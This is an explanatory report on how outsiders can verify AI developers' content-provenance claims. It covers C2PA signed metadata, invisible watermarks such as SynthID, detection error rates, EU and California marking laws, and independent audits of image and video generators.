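# Independent verification of AI developers' content provenance claims

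## What developers have promised and what outsiders can check

Content provenance is information about where a picture, video, recording or text came from and what has happened to it since. Developers of generative AI say they attach this information to what their systems make, so that people who come across the content later can learn that a machine made or edited it. Such a public statement is a provenance claim. Most large developers have made one, and laws in the European Union and California have required the marking itself since August 2026.

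Outsiders are at a disadvantage in checking a provenance claim because the developer knows which of its products apply the mark, often owns the only program that can read it, and has usually run whatever tests exist. Evidence based on the developer's own statements or measurements is self-report. The main alternative is a black-box test, in which an outsider uses the product as a customer would, without access to its code or keys, and examines the output.

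### One image, from generator to feed

A developer can mark an AI-generated image by hiding a signal in its pixels, either while the model generates it or just afterwards. It can also write a provenance record into the file when the user downloads it. A company may mark images from its chat app but overlook those that other businesses order from the same model through its programming interface. Where the code is public, users can switch the marking off. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) noted in *The Stable Signature* that for the open-source image generator Stable Diffusion, this meant disabling a single line of code.

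When someone crops a picture, converts it to another format or takes a screenshot, information stored beside the pixels is often lost because the program writes a new file. This loss is called stripping, even when it is unintentional. *Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs* (2026) reports tests with the common video tool FFmpeg on AI-generated video from four vendors that sign their metadata. Every re-encode removed the signed record, and so did every remux, which moves a video into a new container file without changing the picture data.

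Next the user posts the image. Platforms commonly compress and resize uploads, which can strip a record that had survived until then. If the platform's software looks for a mark before doing this and recognises one, the platform may show viewers a notice that AI made the content, called a platform label, or it may show nothing.

Finally, a journalist saves the image from the feed and uploads it to a detector. If the detector finds no mark, the image may be a genuine photograph, but it is also possible that the AI product never marked it, that cropping damaged the mark, or that the image came from a company whose marks this detector cannot read. A positive result is stronger evidence, but detectors make mistakes, and an attacker can copy a mark onto a real photograph. Making an unmarked file read as marked is called forgery, and making a marked file read as unmarked is called removal.

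### The marks, and who can read them

Outsiders can check signed metadata more freely than any other hidden mark. The leading format, known publicly as Content Credentials, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that grew out of projects at Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft. The record inside a file is called a manifest, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes as a set of signed statements about the file's origin, its edits and any AI involvement. When a product exports an image, its software computes a hash, a short number that changes if the image data changes, and writes it into the manifest. The company then signs the manifest with a private key. Without the company's cooperation or knowledge, anyone with the file can recompute the hash, check the signature against the company's public certificate, and see whether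 the certificate's issuer is on a list of trusted issuers.

A valid signature shows which key signed a file's provenance record, or manifest, and that nobody has altered the record since, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains. The signature does not show that the record's statements are true, so a manifest that credits a human author can pass every test on an AI-generated picture. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a formal analysis of the C2PA specifications, found that some checking programs still accept signing credentials known to be compromised. In one of its examples, Adobe's Inspect tool reported a signature as valid and another checker, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) treats the origin of a file with no manifest as unresolved.

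Some files carry a simpler notice, a metadata field called IPTC Digital Source Type. One of its permitted values means that AI generated the file. The field has no signature, so anyone with a metadata editor can add or delete it.

An invisible watermark is part of the content itself, as slight changes to pixels or sound samples or, in text, as a statistical bias in the choice of words. It can therefore survive a screenshot that destroys the manifest. Reading it takes a detector and usually a secret key. Developers restrict access to both because someone with unlimited use of a detector can adjust an image repeatedly until the detector stops responding, and someone with the key can add the mark to anything. As a result, an outsider has to ask the developer whether the mark is present. For example, SynthID is Google DeepMind's family of invisible watermarks, which OpenAI has also used since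 May 2026. A person who doubts that an image carries SynthID cannot check by opening the file, as they could for a manifest.

A watermark can hold from a few dozen bits to about a thousand, which is enough for an identifier that C2PA can use to link content to its manifest. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) describes how someone with a copy whose manifest has been stripped can read the identifier from the watermark and look up the manifest in an online repository. In mid-September 2026, C2PA's list of methods for this purpose had 53 entries, 44 watermarks and 9 fingerprints.

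Fingerprinting leaves the content unchanged. The developer computes a compact description of each output, stores it, and later compares a queried file with the stored descriptions. Logging is simpler, since the developer keeps a record of the output itself. Only someone who holds the records can run the search, and errors increase with the number of records. Kazempourradi and colleagues say a service with millions of items can tolerate a false-match rate of at most one in ten million comparisons. At that rate, a search through a million records would return a false match for roughly one unregistered image in ten, if the comparisons were independent. The best fingerprints in their benchmark recognised 75.5% of altered copies at the same rate. Watermarking can also interfere with fingerprinting. Embedding a watermark shifted the fingerprints of 62.0% of images past the matching threshold of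 ISCC, an open international standard.

People can see a visible mark, such as a logo in the corner, without any tool, but cropping removes it, and anyone can paste it onto a genuine photograph.

### When does a watermark count as found?

Editing gradually damages a watermark, so a detector's developers must decide how much damage to tolerate. Stable Signature, a method by Fernandez and colleagues, adjusts the last stage of an image generator so that every image it produces carries the same 48-bit signature, a string of 48 zeros and ones. An extractor reads 48 bits from any image, marked or not, and the detector reports a watermark if the number of bits matching the signature reaches a threshold.

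An unmarked image agrees only by luck. If each bit behaves like a fair coin toss, the average count is 24, and the chance of reaching 41 is

P(at least 41 matches) = [C(48,41) + C(48,42) + … + C(48,48)] / 2⁴⁸ ≈ 0.00000031

where C(48,m) is the number of ways to pick m bits out of 48. That comes to about 3 in 10 million. It is the false-positive rate, the share of unmarked items that the detector wrongly flags, and 41 is the lowest threshold that keeps it under one in a million.

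The detection rate, the share of marked items that the detector finds, also matters. If editing flips one bit in five, a marked image agrees with the signature on 38.4 bits on average, which is below the threshold of 41. The chance that it still reaches 41 is the sum of C(48,m) × 0.8ᵐ × 0.2⁴⁸⁻ᵐ for m from 41 to 48, or about 0.23, so the detector misses about 77% of these images.

| Signature and threshold | Unmarked images wrongly flagged | Marked images found, 1 bit in 10 flipped | Marked images found, 1 bit in 5 flipped |
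|---|---|---|---|
| 48 bits, at least 41 match | 3.1 in 10 million | 90% | 23% |
| 48 bits, at least 34 match | 1 in 360 | over 99.9% | 96% |
| 100 bits, at least 75 match | 2.8 in 10 million | over 99.9% | 91% |

Lowering the threshold to 34 makes the damaged images detectable again but increases false alarms. On a platform that receives a billion images a day, the lower threshold would produce about 2.8 million false alarms daily if none of those images carried the mark, against roughly 310 at the higher one. A longer signature works better if the image has room for it. *Robust Watermarking Using Generative Priors Against Image Editing* (2024) describes a similar case, a 100-bit mark with a threshold of 70, which gives 99% detection with 1.6 false alarms per 100,000 unmarked images. So if a developer reports that 80% of the bits survive compression, nobody can work out the detection rate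 without also knowing the signature's length and the threshold.

These figures assume that bits fail independently, and on real content they often don't. Fernandez and colleagues found that their extractor's output on unmarked images was biased and correlated, and they had to correct this before the coin-toss formula applied. For WavMark, an audio watermark, *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes a test on 10,000 genuine samples in which the extracted bits were heavily skewed towards zero, and concludes that the theoretical guarantee fails in practice. The worst case is TrustMark, an open image watermark whose detector tries to repair damaged bits and accepts any valid message that results. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that TrustMark variants flagged 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images, and they advise checking for the specific message the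 verifier expects. A developer's calculated false-positive rate is only a prediction until someone tests it on a large set of genuine, unmarked content.

### Four claims inside one sentence

"We mark our AI-generated images" can mean any of four things, and evidence for one of them often has no bearing on the rest.

1. The mark is deployed: at least some current output carries it. For signed metadata, one fresh file with a valid manifest from the company settles the matter. For a secret-key watermark the proof is usually a positive result from the company's own detector, which is partly self-report.
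2. The company applies it across all its products. One unmarked output refutes this. No number of marked ones can prove it, because there may be an app, a file format or a subscription tier that nobody sampled.
3. The mark is robust, meaning that it survives both ordinary handling and deliberate attack. The claim has no testable content until someone names the edit, the detection rate after it and the false-positive rate at that setting.
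4. Others can detect it. This needs a working detector that people outside the company can actually use, with both error rates low enough for the purpose.

If a developer keeps its watermark detector private, outsiders are largely unable to check any of the four claims for that watermark. They can only run statistical tests on the outputs or attack published watermarks of a similar design.

### From voluntary promises to legal duties

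The first promises were voluntary. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made a set of AI commitments to the White House, including promises to develop robust provenance or watermarking for AI-generated audio and visual content, and tools to determine whether their own systems had made a particular item. In February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, twenty technology companies signed an accord against deceptive AI in that year's elections. The accord also covered provenance and watermarking. Neither document set a performance standard or a penalty.

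Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark the synthetic audio, images, video and text their systems produce in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect that AI made or altered the content. The marking methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, but the Act names no technique and sets no threshold. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, though the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July, gave systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to comply. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the other duties in Article 50, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot, were not delayed. Fines run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm Cooley.

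The detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice that independent experts drew up and the European Commission published on 10 June 2026, as Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, reports. Its core is a two-layer rule. Signatories must put signed, time-stamped metadata into every file format that can hold it, and they must also embed an invisible watermark. The drafters' reason is that no single technique yet meets all four of the Act's criteria for most content. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* accepts one layer in a few cases:

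- Free-form text cannot carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. Very short text needs none, but the duty does cover anything longer than 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).
- Some closed, mainly instructive physical products keep their output inside the device, and there a single layer of either kind will do.

Fingerprinting and logging are optional and are not sufficient on their own. A signatory may replace the two required layers with another method if it can prove to the authorities that the method performs at least as well. The Code also requires signatories to test their marks and offer detectors for them.

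As of 18 November 2026, the European Commission listed 103 signatories to the Code's section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Enforcement will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, according to the Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). Other companies may use different measures but should be able to explain and document how those satisfy the Act. An OpenAI image with a manifest but no watermark would appear to contradict a commitment OpenAI signed. If the image came from Midjourney, which is not on the list, the company could still have met the Act some other way.

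California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day, 2 August 2026. The legislature passed it in 2024 with a start date of 1 January 2026, then postponed it in an October 2025 bill, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025). The act covers images, video and audio, but not text. Eight weeks after it took effect, another bill, SB 1000, changed much of it, effective immediately. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) lists the changes. The law used to apply only to systems with more than a million monthly users, and now applies to any generative system that the public in California can use. Developers no longer have to offer users a visible mark, but they must still embed a hidden one and provide a free tool that reads it.

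The hidden mark has to convey the company's name, the system and its version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. The bill text reproduced by CalMatters (2026) also requires the mark to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", to the extent technically feasible. Signed metadata can hold all of these details but is easy to strip, while a watermark is harder to remove but can hold little data. The law lets the mark supply the details through a link to a permanent website, so a watermark that carries only an identifier could qualify. A developer that tries to meet both requirements will probably end up with something close to the EU's two layers.

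Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts as a separate violation. The state's Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsels can sue. On 30 September, the day SB 1000 became law, the governor also announced a ban on deleting digital watermarks (Governor of California, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). TechInformed reports that duties for large platforms begin on 1 January 2027, and those for makers of cameras and other recording devices on 1 January 2028.

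The EU's grace period for older systems ended on 2 December 2026. In *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, Jarovsky (2026) alerted providers to the date and the fines. No public enforcement step under Article 50(2) was known by 5 December, but three days is too short to draw any conclusions from that.

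## What company documents and adoption counts show

Because there are no enforcement decisions, most of what the public knows about compliance comes from companies' own announcements, help pages and model documentation. Researchers have scored these documents, and industry bodies and the European Commission have counted members and signatories. This is the weakest kind of evidence, because most of it was gathered without anyone outside the company examining any generated files.

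### Scoring companies on what they publish

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked 16 companies against the 2023 White House commitments. The companies were the seven original signatories, eight that joined in September 2023, and Apple, which joined in 2024. The researchers used the wording of the eight commitments to break them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Press reports, leaks and outside analysis did not count. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

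Four indicators cover provenance: marks for audio, marks for visual content, a tool for checking whether the company's system made an item, and work with the industry on a shared framework. Companies averaged 92% on these four, and 14 of the 16 companies received full scores. This was the highest average for any commitment, compared with 53% across all 30 indicators.

That result overstates how common marking was at the end of 2024, because half of the companies made no image, video or audio models and many of those got the points by default. Anthropic, for example, scored 100% although it generated no images or audio. The eight companies that did have such models averaged about 84%. Six had full marks, Stability AI had 75% and Apple had zero.

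Even for those eight, the score measures documentation. Amazon earned its point for visual content by stating that every image and video from its Nova models carries a watermark. Adobe earned its point for audio with a web app that lets creators sign their own work, which is different from marking AI-generated sound. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them, so a company would not necessarily have lost its point over one unmarked product. A zero means only that they found no adequate documentation, and they acknowledge that companies may be doing more than they publish. They recommend that future commitments include a way for the public to verify them.

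The promise covered only systems that a company introduced after developing its watermarking system, so the company could let older products keep producing unmarked images without breaking it.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of disclosure. The indicator that bears on provenance is whether the company discloses the mechanisms for detecting content that its model generated. Under that wording, a company could earn the point by describing a detector that no outsider can use.

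The index also scores one flagship model per company, and 12 of the 13 models produced only text. It assessed Google on Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI on o3, so it did not cover the image generators about which both companies make provenance claims. The one image model was Midjourney V7, and Midjourney tied with xAI for the lowest total, 14 out of 100. Adobe and Microsoft declined to take part, and Stability AI did not reply.

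The documents are also becoming less informative. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, though part of the drop may come from stricter indicators. Only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier.

### Four ways to count C2PA adoption

C2PA adoption figures are less solid evidence than they appear, because "adoption" can mean the number of member organisations, certified products, signed files, or files that still have a manifest when an outsider samples the web.

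In February, C2PA (2026) announced that more than 6,000 "members and affiliates" had live applications of Content Credentials. The Content Authenticity Initiative, a separate group that Adobe founded to promote the standard, reports the same figure as its own membership in *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*. So the 6,000 is probably a count of supporters, and neither organisation has shown that each of them has a working product. C2PA membership also has tiers. In July 2026, C2PA announced that TikTok had moved from general member to the steering committee, which gives TikTok more say over the standard but does not itself add manifests to files.

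C2PA opened its conformance programme in June 2025 and lists the products that pass in its Conformance Explorer. There is no known published total. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Marketplace* is a broader directory of products that use Content Credentials. It marks the certified ones with a tick, so counting every entry would overstate the number of certified products.

**Signed files.** Nobody is known to have published a total for these either. Companies sign files on their own systems, and there is no central register. Google says it has put SynthID watermarks on 100 billion images, videos and audio clips, a widely repeated figure that also appears in PhotoWorkout (2026), but this is not a count of files with a manifest.

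The only known outside sample of how many images carry a manifest comes from IPTC, the press standards body that defines the unsigned source field. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that its crawler, Metawatch, found manifests in 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) on 1 July 2026, up from 0.09% on 19 May. Thirteen of the 15 were valid. Of the other two images, one had changed after signing, which typically happens when a delivery network recompresses a picture, and one had an expired certificate.

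Four of the 15 were on IPTC's own website, and without them the share is about 0.16%. Most of the others were on news sites in countries such as Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Chad. With numbers this small, one editor's choice of illustrations can change the result. IPTC is independent of the AI developers, but it signs its own images and so has some stake in the standard. There is no known random sample of the web as a whole.

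Even a perfect sample would be hard to interpret, because the share an outsider finds is a product of three others:

share found = (share of images made with tools that can sign) × (share of those that the tools signed) × (share of manifests that survived publication)

A result of 0.22% could mean that 2.2% of web images started out signed and one manifest in ten survived, or that 0.44% started out signed and half the manifests survived. A developer could sign everything it makes and still barely appear in the count.

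The sample shows that some OpenAI images carry signed metadata and that some of this metadata survives on other people's websites. OpenAI had signed six of the 15 files, more than anyone else, and only two of the 15 failed validation, so at least four of the six were valid.

### What certification and a valid signature prove

The conformance programme covers products that create or read Content Credentials and the authorities that issue certificates, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*. Reviewers check whether a product handles manifests as the specification requires and whether it meets security requirements, which have two levels. The Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* compares the programme to the ones for Bluetooth and Wi-Fi and reports that Google's Pixel 10 phone reached the higher level. Certification is better evidence than a press release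 because someone outside the company has reviewed the product. But it applies to one product at a time and does not show whether the company's other products sign their output at all.

Many signatures also predate the certification programme. Before it began, checking tools relied on an interim list of trusted certificates. C2PA froze that list on 1 January 2026, but files signed while an old certificate was in force remain valid under the older trust model. A "valid" result may therefore mean either that a certified product signed the file or that the signer was on the earlier list. C2PA encourages tool makers to show users the difference.

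*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* points out that the C2PA specifications make only two security claims. A conforming checker can detect tampering with the provenance record, and it can detect changes to the file outside an "exclusion range", a set of positions that the check skips. The study argues for a stronger guarantee covering every bit, including metadata outside the C2PA record. Until then, someone may be able to alter such metadata without a checker detecting it. Neither claim concerns whether the content is true, and *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* says that verification cannot reveal events that nobody recorded or establish that the scene is real.

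C2PA tells consumers they can trust that the data "was captured correctly" because a trusted implementation signed it. Nikon's Z6III camera is a counterexample. On 27 August 2025, Nikon (2025) released firmware for the camera with an authenticity service meant to increase the credibility of images. Within days, according to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, the photographer Adam Horshack showed that people could get around the authenticity check with the camera's multiple-exposure function, which combines several frames into one picture, and produced a fraudulent image with a Nikon signature.

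Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service. Later that month it emailed registered users a notice, which Nikon Rumors reproduced in *Nikon sent out a new notice*. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon decided to revoke every certificate it had issued, which would include those for authentic photographs.

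The signature on such a fraudulent image was genuine, but the record was wrong about where the picture came from. Revoking a certificate helps only if checking tools look up whether it is still valid, and some tools accept credentials known to be compromised. That is presumably why PetaPixel titled its 2025 report *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*.

An AI developer has less reason to forge a record that labels content as AI-made. The risk for AI content is mostly that a signed record leaves out the AI step, or that an AI-generated picture carries a camera's signature.

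### Announcements and signatories

On 19 May 2026, OpenAI made one of the year's largest provenance commitments in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). The company had been adding Content Credentials to its images since 2024, starting with DALL·E 3. It announced that it had become a conforming C2PA generator, that images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API would carry SynthID through a partnership with Google, and that the public could try a preview of a verification tool. It extended SynthID to "supported" audio on 31 July and its provenance work to text in the EU on 5 October, to comply with the AI Act.

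OpenAI's help page states that images from all three products include both marks, without exception. This is a useful claim because a single unmarked image from any of the three would refute it. The claim about audio is looser, since OpenAI can answer that an unmarked clip was not of a supported kind. The announcement states that watermarks can survive changes such as screenshots better than metadata does, but it gives no detection rate or false-positive rate. All of these claims are only commitments until someone tests them, and the same is true for Nvidia, Kakao and ElevenLabs, the other companies that PhotoWorkout counts as SynthID adopters.

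The list of signatories to the EU Code of Practice is also a list of commitments. The European Commission describes a signature as signalling an "intention to adhere" to the Code. The section for providers has 103 signatories, and the section for deployers, the organisations that use AI systems to publish content, has 219. The Commission counts 266 different signatories, so 56 signed both sections. Not all 103 provider signatories run a large generator. They include Lufthansa and the Barcelona Provincial Council as well as OpenAI, and makers of marking and detection tools may also sign that section.

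A company's absence from the provider list is also weak evidence that it doesn't mark its content. Adobe, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, Midjourney and xAI were not on the list as of 18 November. Yet three of the 15 files in IPTC's sample had Adobe's signature, and Amazon says it watermarks all visual content from Nova.

Signing still matters to an auditor because the Code gives outsiders a specific written standard for a signatory's files, which the White House commitments never did. The European Commission says market surveillance authorities will assess the methods of each company that has not signed.

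### Which of the four claims can documents test?

Company documents cannot confirm any of the four claims. They are more useful for refuting or narrowing a claim, because a company has little reason to admit to a gap that does not exist.

C2PA's list of conforming products is the best available document for checking deployment claims. It is not fully independent, because OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Adobe have all sat on C2PA's steering committee.

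Company documents are most useful for checking coverage across products, though they can only show gaps. OpenAI's July update implies that the audio it covers did not carry SynthID before then, and no outside test is needed to establish that. Auditors can use qualifiers such as "supported", and lists that name three products when a company has more, to decide where to look for unmarked output.

On robustness, even when a developer publishes figures, as Google has for SynthID, they are its own measurements of its own watermark.

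Company documents can establish that a detection tool exists and who may use it. OpenAI's tool is open to the public, and the company says it will draw no definite conclusion when the tool finds no mark, because marks can be lost. This policy is sensible, but it means the tool cannot show whether OpenAI left an image unmarked. To check that, someone has to generate an image with an OpenAI model and inspect the file.

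## Inspecting the files that AI products produce

Anyone with an ordinary account can inspect the files an AI product produces. The researcher enters a fixed prompt and saves the result with the product's download button, since a screenshot would lose the metadata. A program such as ExifTool then lists every metadata field in the file, including the IPTC source field if the company filled it in. A C2PA checker validates the manifest, if there is one. The researcher also runs whatever watermark detectors are open to the public and looks at the picture for a logo or caption.

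A missing manifest is harder to interpret than a valid one, because it may have been stripped anywhere between the model and the user's disk. A negative watermark result applies only to the few watermarks that have a public detector.

### Fifty image generators

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig of Maastricht University applied this method to 50 image generators in *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025). The journal version, *Missing the Mark* (2026), gives the same headline percentages, so it describes products as they were in 2025.

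The researchers found most of the products through search. They searched Google for "AI image generation" and took ten companies that ran their own models and offered free images in Europe. The same query in Google and in Apple's App Store produced 30 more products, the top 15 from each. The researchers sorted these 30 by whether the product disclosed the outside model it ran on. The last ten came from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Five were the most downloaded image models that visitors could try on the model's own page, and five were trending "Spaces", small apps hosted on the site.

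The researchers gave each system at least two prompts at its standard settings. One was neutral, "A PhD student", and the other was "A beautiful deep fake photograph of Donald Trump in the McDonald's". If a system refused the second, they asked for a fake photograph of the river Maas flooding Maastricht. They included a deepfake because the EU AI Act requires visible disclosure only for deepfakes, so a company might label only those. None of the 50 systems visibly labeled the deepfake without also labeling the image of the student.

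The researchers counted a system as marked if they detected a machine-readable mark or if the company's documentation said that it used one. If they found a hidden watermark in only some of a system's images, they gave it a partial score, which still counted towards the total.

| Type of system | Examples | Tested | Marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company running its own model | ChatGPT, Gemini, Midjourney | 10 | 8 |
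| Product built on another developer's disclosed model | Bing Image Creator, Canva | 15 | 6 |
| Open model or app on Hugging Face | Stable Diffusion, FLUX.1-dev | 10 | 2 |
| Product that does not disclose its model | Starryai, WOMBO Dream | 15 | 3 |
| Total | | 50 | 19 (38%) |

Twelve of the 19 systems used metadata, and five of those used a C2PA manifest: ChatGPT, Adobe Firefly, Runway, Bing Image Creator and Mistral's chatbot Le Chat. Eight systems used an invisible watermark. Gemini used both metadata and a watermark.

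Nine systems (18%) could put a visible label on the picture. Five of the nine let users remove it, with a checkbox or by paying for a subscription, so only four (8%) always applied one.

The 38% figure includes five systems that watermarked only some of their images. Without them, the total falls from 19 systems to 14, or 28%. But 38% is a share of products, so ChatGPT counts the same as a little-known app. Since most companies running their own models did mark their images, the share of all AI-generated images that were marked when they were created was probably higher.

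### Marks that stop at the developer's own app

Outside the group of companies running their own models, only 11 of 40 systems used any mark. Many of the others ran on models from Stability AI, Black Forest Labs or OpenAI, all of which use some kind of mark themselves. The gap was widest on Hugging Face, where all five of the popular models that visitors could try on the models' own pages produced unmarked images. Three were versions of Stable Diffusion and two were based on Black Forest Labs' FLUX.

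Most developers add the watermark after generation, in the software that surrounds the model in their own app. Images that a business orders through the programming interface may therefore not be marked, and someone who downloads the model can run it without the watermarking code. Methods such as Stable Signature avoid this by changing the generator itself. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig recommend marking at the model stage for the same reason, and note that this would involve a small number of model developers instead of thousands of small app makers.

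Some apps add their own mark to images, and that mark may identify the company that built the app but not the developer of the model. Canva's Dream Lab ran on a model from the Australian company Leonardo, and its images carried metadata. Images made on Leonardo's own site with its own model carried no mark.

The researchers also found an invisible watermark in files from six products whose makers did not mention it. They detected it with an open-source program that Stability AI and Black Forest Labs use to watermark images from their models. The app makers most likely ran the published code at its default settings, which add the watermark. A study of company documents would have missed all six products. Because the program can add the watermark as well as read it, a positive result suggests which family of models an app uses but does not prove it.

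In five of those six products, only some images had the watermark. This could happen if an app switches between models, and the researchers tried several models where an app offered a choice. False alarms from the detector would produce a similar pattern.

An unmarked image from a third-party app refutes a developer's claim only if the claim covers that app. For example, an unmarked image requested directly from OpenAI's API would contradict the company's May 2026 promise, but one from a third-party app that uses the API would not, because the app may have lost the manifest when it converted the file.

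### How much the count takes on trust

The scoring rule counted a system as marked if the company said so in its documentation, so the results still relied partly on self-report. The first version of the paper, *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025), found 18 marked systems in a slightly different sample and listed Meta among the companies with hidden watermarks. Meta had not released a detector, so the evidence for its watermark was Meta's own statement.

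The revised sample did not include Meta, and all 19 marked systems in it have a type of mark that the researchers' tools could read, so the rule probably added nothing to the final count. It could still distort a future count. If two companies used the same secret watermark and only one mentioned it on its website, the rule would score that company as marked and the other as unmarked, although an outsider could not verify either watermark.

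Google's watermark is harder to verify independently. The researchers found usable detectors for two invisible watermarks, the open-source one and Google's, and built both detectors into their tool. The open-source detector runs on the tester's own computer, and anyone can read its code. The sample code in Google Cloud's *Verify an image's digital watermark* requires the user to log in, then sends the image to a model on Google's servers, which returns a decision. Google Cloud's help pages also state that its Imagen models add SynthID by default, so Google supplies both the claim and the test of it. Gemini's place among the 19 does not depend on this test, since its images also had metadata that anyone could read.

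Relying on Google also makes the test hard to repeat. In *SynthID API “caller does not have permission” error*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reported that the check had stopped working around "10.05.2025" and now returned a permission error. This is a single report, and Google's help page still described the feature in January 2026. But if Google closes the service, nobody can reproduce the Maastricht result for Google's watermark.

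Other weaknesses in the design would make the count too low. Some of the 31 systems scored as unmarked may use a private watermark that their developers have never announced. A few systems had no save button, and the researchers acknowledge that their workarounds for downloading images may have lost metadata.

### Ten popular tools in September 2026

A partly overlapping team has since inspected a smaller set of newer files. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) asked ten widely used AI tools on 21 September 2026 for a realistic image and a realistic video of a person walking down the street. Some tools made only one of the two, so there were 17 files in total. The researchers ran four free checks on every file: a metadata reader, the Content Credentials Verify tool, OpenAI's verification tool and Google's SynthID check inside Gemini. They later posted the files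 on social platforms.

Fifteen of the 17 files carried a provenance signal that a machine could read. The other two both came from Luma, which put only a visible watermark on them. Five of the ten products had also been in the 2025 sample:

| Product | Marks in the 2025 study (images) | Marks in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | C2PA | C2PA, SynthID |
| Google Gemini | Other metadata, SynthID | C2PA, SynthID, visible watermark |
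| Adobe | C2PA | C2PA |
| Runway | C2PA | C2PA, SynthID (image only) |
| Grok (xAI) | Other metadata | C2PA |

Nine of the ten tools used a machine-readable mark in 2026, compared with eight of the ten companies running their own models in 2025. That difference is too small to count as progress, but the type of mark did change. Google and xAI moved to signed metadata, and OpenAI added a watermark. Both OpenAI files had signed metadata and a watermark, though one was a video from its Playground, the testing page for developers, rather than from ChatGPT.

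The watermark in Runway's image may be there because Runway adopted SynthID for its own model, or because the image came from another company's model inside Runway's app. The file alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

The test took place during the EU's grace period for older systems, so Luma's unmarked files do not prove a violation. It also used at most one image and one video per tool, and ten well-known names do not represent the whole market. There is no known 2026 repeat of the 50-system study, so it is unclear whether open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, or small apps built on other companies' models have caught up. No independent inspection of this kind is known for AI-generated speech or music.

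### 605 video clips, and what their metadata proves

A much larger test covered video. For *Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs*, the company TokenRhythm Technologies spent $294 on 605 clips from 19 commercial video models. It bought them through OpenRouter, which resells access to many developers' models. The Maastricht study had found marks going missing on this route.

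Clips from 18 of the 19 models carried provenance metadata. Eight models used C2PA and ten used tags from GB 45438, a Chinese standard for labelling AI-generated content. Measured the way the Maastricht researchers measured images, that would be a 95% score. But TokenRhythm went on to ask how much a buyer could prove from the metadata, and it distinguished four levels:

1. The signature is mathematically valid and the file has not changed since signing.
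2. The signer is an organisation that the checker has decided to trust.
3. The manifest's statements match what the buyer ordered, for example the model's name.
4. The company really ran that model at full quality. No signature on a file can show this.

Only BytePlus, which sells the Seedance models, reached the third level at scale. All 187 clips from three of its models carried a manifest that named the model the buyer had ordered. TokenRhythm tested its checker on 18 invalid files, including clips with altered bytes, forged signers and manifests moved from other clips, and the checker caught all of them.

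Grok's clips were also signed, but the signatures are not evidence that xAI made them. A signer's certificate normally comes from an authority that vouches for the signer's identity. For each of the 142 Grok clips, the signing software had created a new authority, labeled "LOCAL USE ONLY", just for that clip. Anyone can create such an authority and sign a file as "Grok Imagine". A platform can still use a manifest like this to identify content as AI-generated, provided nobody has a reason to fake it.

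The single clip from Runway's Gen-4.5 failed validation because the checker rejected its signing credential, even though the certificate led back to an issuer on C2PA's trust list. The certificates for BytePlus and for Black Forest Labs' FLUX.3 led back to an issuer that Mozilla trusts for email but that is not on C2PA's list. TokenRhythm accepted them because it had written its own list of acceptable signers for each company. Based on these results, a checker that relied strictly on C2PA's list would have accepted none of the eight C2PA models.

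This seems to conflict with the September test, in which Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues recorded Grok's and Runway's files as "C2PA verifiable". The files may have differed, since one team bought video clips through a reseller and the other used the tools directly. "Verifiable" may also have meant only that the Verify tool found and displayed a manifest. An audit that counts manifests should therefore state which levels each one passed and whose list of trusted signers it was checked against.

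The Chinese tags are even weaker evidence. All 209 clips that had them contained the expected fields, but each company used one producer code for all its models. Checking the integrity fields requires a key that buyers do not have, so an outsider can read the tag but cannot tell whether someone has changed it.

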